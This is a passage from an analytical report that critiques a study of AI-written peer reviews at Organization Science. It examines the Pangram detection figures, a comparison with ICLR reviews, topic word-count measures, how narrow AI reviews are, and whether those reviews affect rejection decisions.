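Papers that pass the first screen go to reviewers, some of whom also use AI. Gartenberg and colleagues scored the reviews with the same version of Pangram they used for submissions. This time they scored the full text, but only for the 79% of reviews that reviewers typed or pasted into ScholarOne, not those uploaded as PDFs.

### How many reviews the editors scored

The study is unclear about whether 10,389 is the number of typed reviews or of all reviews. Its introduction mentions "10,389 text-inputted reviews", but the data section gives the share of reviews that were typed, 79%, and then says that the submissions were "reviewed 10,389 times", which sounds like a count of all reviews. WashU repeats the second wording, and the final version in the journal's May–June issue keeps the ambiguity. Applying the 79% gives about 13,150 reviews in total if 10,389 counts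 only the typed ones, or only about 8,210 scored by Pangram if it counts them all.

The published regressions give two conflicting clues about how many typed reviews Pangram scored. One regression compares reviews of the same paper and reviews by the same reviewer, and uses 7,570 reviews. The editors' software evidently drops cases that have nothing to be compared with, because the number of cases in the regressions on the readability of abstracts falls from 18,642 to 10,076 when the editors add author fixed effects. Among the reviews, it would drop any that was the only typed one for its paper or from its reviewer. If Pangram scored 8,210 reviews, the software dropped only about 640. That seems too few, because about a third of papers with two reviewers should have one typed review and one PDF, and many of the 2,519 reviewers probably reviewed for the journal only once. This clue favors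 10,389 typed reviews.

Organization Science sent 3,801 papers to review, so a total of 13,150 reviews would average 3.5 per paper, and 10,389 would average 2.7. An average of 3.5 is high for a journal that asks for at least two reviews, but it would make sense if the total included reviews of revised papers. The editors don't say whether it does, so the safest description is that Pangram scored between 8,200 and 10,400 reviews.

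Leaving out the PDFs could matter more. The share of all reviews with AI text is:

overall share = 0.79 × share among typed reviews + 0.21 × share among PDFs

If 30% of typed reviews contain AI text, the overall share is 24% when no PDFs do, 34% when half do, and 45% when all do (derived figures). It is more plausible that no PDFs contain AI text than that all do, because someone who copies a review from a chatbot can paste it into the form. The trend could also be wrong if reviewers moved from PDFs to typing after 2022. The editors could check for that shift without opening any files, since they already know which reviews are PDFs. Scoring 200 randomly chosen PDFs would cost around $100 at the price implied by their estimate.

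### The share of reviews with AI text

Over 30% of recent reviews showed some AI writing, a smaller share than among submissions. The number of reviews with Pangram scores of 30–70% grew fastest. Scalene (2026), a newsletter about peer review, quotes "nearly 40%" from the editors' second follow-up essay, which also mentions a small but growing group above 70%. In the third essay, Organization Science again gave the figure as "over 30%". The two figures may come from different months. With 130 to 170 typed reviews a month, chance can move a monthly share near 35% by seven or eight percentage points in either direction (a derived figure).

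The editors chart the reviews from before ChatGPT but don't give a false positive rate for them. If the rate were 5%, as it was for abstracts above the 15% line, an observed share of 30% would mean a true share of about 26%, assuming Pangram missed no AI text.

Reviews average about 1,120 words, or roughly three of Pangram's usual windows. If the editors averaged the window scores, as they did for manuscripts, a review with two human-written windows and one AI-written window would score about 0.33. The fastest-growing band may therefore include many reviews in which the reviewer wrote the main criticisms and a chatbot wrote the rest.

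The editors also tested whether AI-written papers tend to get AI-written reviews. Without adjustment, the average score of a paper's reviews is 0.176 higher when the paper's score is 1 than when it is 0. Most of this difference arises because AI use in both papers and reviews grew over time. Among papers from the same quarter, and after adjusting for where the authors work, the difference falls to 0.038. The remaining difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Authors and reviewers in some subfields may both use more AI, or reviewers may quote AI-written sentences from the paper, which would raise the review's score.

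### Comparison with a machine-learning conference

In November 2025, Pangram (2025) analyzed reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. It classified 21% of them, or 15,899 reviews, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in over half. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 15,899 is 21% of about 75,700 reviews, but Pangram gives the total as 70,000.

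Pangram tested its detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews as a control. The detector wrongly labeled about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited, one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited, and none as fully AI-generated. False positives therefore can't explain the 21%, although Pangram ran this test itself.

The conference figure is not directly comparable with the journal's "over 30%". Pangram counted reviews that an early version of its newer detector labeled as fully AI-generated, while the journal's figure covers reviews with any detectable AI writing. The closest match at the journal is the band above 70%, which contained 188 reviews after ChatGPT's release, according to the appendix. Even if all of them had arrived in the final twelve months, they would have made up about 12% of that year's typed reviews (a derived figure that assumes an even flow of reviews). Fully AI-written reviews seem to have been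 clearly less common at Organization Science than at the conference.

Machine-learning researchers work with language models and may be more willing to use them. ICLR also allows reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, so the "over half" includes some permitted use. Its rules treat a fully AI-written review as a possible ethics violation. AI text was more common in ICLR's reviews than in its papers, 61% of which were mostly human-written, whereas at Organization Science it was more common in submissions than in reviews.

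### What the reviews talk about

To measure what reviewers pay attention to, Gartenberg and colleagues count words from five lists:

| Topic | Examples of words counted |
|---|---|
| Theory | Mechanism, framework, hypothesis, construct |
| Contribution | Novel, gap, implications, extend |
| Clarity | Confusing, grammar, readable, organization |
| Data | Sample, interview, measure, validity |
| Empirics | Regression, robust, endogeneity, did |

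They divide each count by the total for all five lists, so that long and short reviews are comparable. Suppose a review has 20 theory words, 10 on contribution, 8 on clarity, 14 on data and 8 on empirics. Theory's share is 20/60, or 33%, and data's share is 14/60, or 23%.

The shares add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls. If the reviewer adds ten theory words and changes nothing else, the share for data drops from 23% to 20%, even though the review discusses the data as much as before. A shift "away from data" may therefore mean only that AI reviews contain more theory words. Counts per thousand words would show whether AI reviews also use fewer data words.

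Some of the words are also poor signs of their topic. "Organization" is on the clarity list, presumably to catch comments on how a paper is organized, but in this journal it usually refers to the paper's subject. "Did" is listed as an abbreviation for difference-in-differences, a statistical method. Unless the program is case-sensitive, it counts "the authors did not explain this" as a remark about statistics. It also counts "construct validity" twice, once as theory and once as data.

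The editors then estimate how each share changes with the AI score:

shareₘᵣ = μₘ + ρᵣ + β × AI scoreₘᵣ + εₘᵣ

Here m is the manuscript and r the reviewer. The manuscript fixed effect μ accounts for papers that invite more comments on theory, and the reviewer fixed effect ρ accounts for people who always write a lot about theory. If one of a paper's two reviewers used AI, the regression compares that reviewer's departure from their usual emphasis with the other reviewer's. Since both reviewed the same paper at about the same time, general changes in reviewing over the years largely cancel out.

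This is the most careful comparison in the study, but it can't rule out every other explanation. A reviewer may use a chatbot when short of time or unfamiliar with a paper's method, and might have written less about the data in those cases even without it.

The next table gives the change for each topic, in standard deviations, as the AI score goes from 0 to 1. The last column compares reviews scoring above 70% with those below 30%, without adjustment. That column is correct only if the appendix charts the topics in the same order as the regression table, and the signs of the results are consistent with that order.

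| Measure | Change (SD) | Standard error | 95% range (derived) | Raw difference in share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | +0.251 | 0.106 | 0.04 to 0.46 | +5.7 |
| Contribution | +0.127 | 0.116 | −0.10 to 0.35 | +2.8 |
| Clarity | −0.016 | 0.104 | −0.22 to 0.19 | −1.0 |
| Data | −0.279 | 0.109 | −0.49 to −0.07 | −6.0 |
| Empirics | −0.102 | 0.108 | −0.31 to 0.11 | −1.4 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | −2.388 | 0.111 | −2.61 to −2.17 | – |

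Only theory and data change significantly, and the changes are modest. Theory's share is 0.19 SD higher in a review scoring 0.80 than in one by the same person scoring 0.05, which would move a typical review from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The evidence is also weaker than the usual stars in a regression table would indicate, because the editors tested five topics at once. A strict correction for five tests requires a p-value below 0.01. Both results miss this threshold, data narrowly at about 0.0105 and theory at 0.018 (derived figures). Contribution and empirics may also shift, since their ranges include effects as large as those for theory and data.

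The fall in readability is far too large to be due to chance. It is about two and a half times the fall for abstracts by the same author, although the editors may have standardized the two on different scales. Part of the fall could come from formatting. Pangram notes that AI-written reviews favor bold headings with short labels, and chatbots often write in lists. If a program doesn't detect where a heading or list item ends, it treats several as one very long sentence, which lowers the Flesch score. The editors don't say how they handled this.

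Review length hardly changed with AI score. Reviews with a score of 1 were 27 words longer than those with a score of 0, with a standard error of 48 words. Pangram found that AI-written reviews at ICLR were longer, but it compared averages across different reviewers. The ICLR reviewers who use AI may write long reviews anyway, or machine-learning reviewers may let the chatbot write at greater length.

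### Whether AI reviews are narrower

The editors also claim that AI reviews are "much narrower than human ones". Their evidence is a chart that plots each review as a point. The chart uses principal component analysis to condense each review's five topic shares into two scores, which preserve as much of the variation between reviews as possible.

The horizontal axis runs from data and empirics on the left to theory on the right and captures 33.0% of the variation. The vertical axis runs from theory and data at the bottom to clarity and contribution at the top and captures another 27.6%. Around each group of reviews, the editors draw an ellipse meant to contain 95% of the points. The ellipse for reviews scoring above 70% is smaller than the one for reviews with no detected AI. It stays smaller when they compare equal numbers, 188 of each according to the appendix. (The main text says 118,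 probably a slip.)

A smaller ellipse means that AI reviews resemble each other more, not that each one covers less. If one human reviewer wrote almost entirely about the data and another almost entirely about theory, their reviews would land far apart on the chart and produce a large ellipse. Two AI reviews that covered all five topics equally would land on the same spot and produce a tiny ellipse, although each covered more topics than either human review. To find out whether individual AI reviews are narrower, the editors would have to measure how evenly each review covers the topics.

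Similarity still makes reviews less useful, because an editor who picks a methods expert and a theorist wants two different reports. Scalene summarizes a preprint on reviews of statistical analyses in which AI and human reviewers mostly found different problems, and the humans contributed judgment and context that the AI lacked. If that is also true in management, an AI review might add something to a set of human reviews but be a poor replacement for one of them.

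The size of the difference is also uncertain. The two axes leave out 39% of the variation. The chart doesn't adjust for the paper or the reviewer, so the 188 AI reviews would also cluster if they happened to concern similar papers. Chance also makes the shares vary more in reviews with fewer topic words. If a quarter of the topic words a reviewer tends to use are about theory, the share in a review with 20 topic words will typically differ from that by about ten percentage points, and in one with 60 by less than six (derived figures). If chatbots use words like "framework" and "robust" more often than people do, the shares in AI reviews will vary less for this reason alone.

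### What word counts leave out

Counting words can show that reviewers' attention has shifted, but not whether a comment is right or whether the author can use it. "The data are well suited to the question" and "the sample excludes every firm that failed, which reverses the main result" each contain one word from the data list, but the second could keep a journal from publishing an error. Because comments with the same count can differ this much in value, a review with fewer data words may be better than one with more.

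Studies that directly compare the quality of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) used 124 papers that university faculty had submitted to a service for feedback before sending them to journals. Experts had picked the human reviewers, who were well paid. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under the same guidelines. A second AI model and, for a sample, former journal editors compared the reviews with their sources hidden. They judged the AI reviews better on every criterion, and the AI made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

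King and Worthington also cite two comparisons of human and AI reviews at medical journals, which had conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

These results don't show that the AI-written reviews at Organization Science were good, because King and Worthington used a newer model than the journal's reviewers had, at its highest reasoning setting and with detailed instructions. A reviewer in 2024 may have pasted in a paper and asked for two pages of comments. But the results weaken the editors' broader statement that AI reviews "are not equivalent to (or better than) human reviews", which rests on readability formulas and word counts. The journal could ask its senior editors to rate a random sample of old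 reviews without seeing the AI scores.

### Whether AI reviews change decisions

Gartenberg and colleagues test whether papers with AI-written reviews are more likely to be rejected. They average the AI scores of each paper's reviews for 3,470 reviewed papers and compare papers from the same quarter, adjusting for the paper's own AI score. The probability of rejection rises by 0.033 as the reviews' average AI score goes from 0 to 1, but the standard error is 0.061, so the increase is not statistically significant. The paper's own AI score still predicts rejection, with a coefficient of 0.109.

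The editors take the first result as little evidence of an effect, but its 95% interval is wide, running from −0.09 to 0.15. Replacing entirely human reviews with entirely AI ones could therefore lower the rejection rate by as much as nine percentage points or raise it by as much as 15. Few papers come close to having only AI reviews. If one of three reviews scores 0.90 and the others 0.02, the average is 0.31, and the effect on the rejection rate, compared with three human reviews, would be between about −2.5 and +4.5 points (all derived figures). One AI review therefore probably doesn't change the average outcome much.

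The editors report in an endnote that results were similar for papers with at least one review above 70%, but they give no numbers. With at most 188 such papers, this check would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way (calculated for this report), so it can rule out only fairly large effects.

The editors think it "very likely" that their colleagues ignore AI-written reviews and rely on their own judgment or on the human reviewers. In the third follow-up essay, they state this as fact. Thiel instead takes the same result to mean that AI-assisted reviews "are not systematically distorting outcomes". She adds that reviewers presumably consider their reports adequate, since they sign off on them. She argues that if covert and uncontrolled AI use is already harmless, an open system trained on the journal's own papers might do better than a tired reviewer with too little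 time.

Both readings go beyond the data. An average effect of zero is compatible with many wrong decisions. If AI reviews caused editors to reject five good papers in a hundred and invite revisions of five bad ones, the rejection rate would stay the same. If the editors are right that their colleagues compensate for AI reviews, the result doesn't show what would happen if there were fewer human reviews to rely on.

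The journal has the data to distinguish the two explanations, because each reviewer also recommends a decision. At ICLR, Pangram found that reviews with more AI text gave papers higher scores. If AI-written reviews at Organization Science are also more lenient, but papers that receive them are rejected as often as other papers, editors must be giving those reviews less weight. If the recommendations are about the same as those of human reviewers and editors follow them equally often, that would support Thiel's explanation. The editors have published neither comparison.

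Thiel also proposes that an AI assistant help reviewers with theory and the literature, leaving them more time for the methods. The topic results fit this proposal to some extent, since AI-written reviews already lean towards theory. But reviewers would have to spend the time they save on checking the data, and at Organization Science, data made up a smaller share of the discussion in reviews with more AI text.
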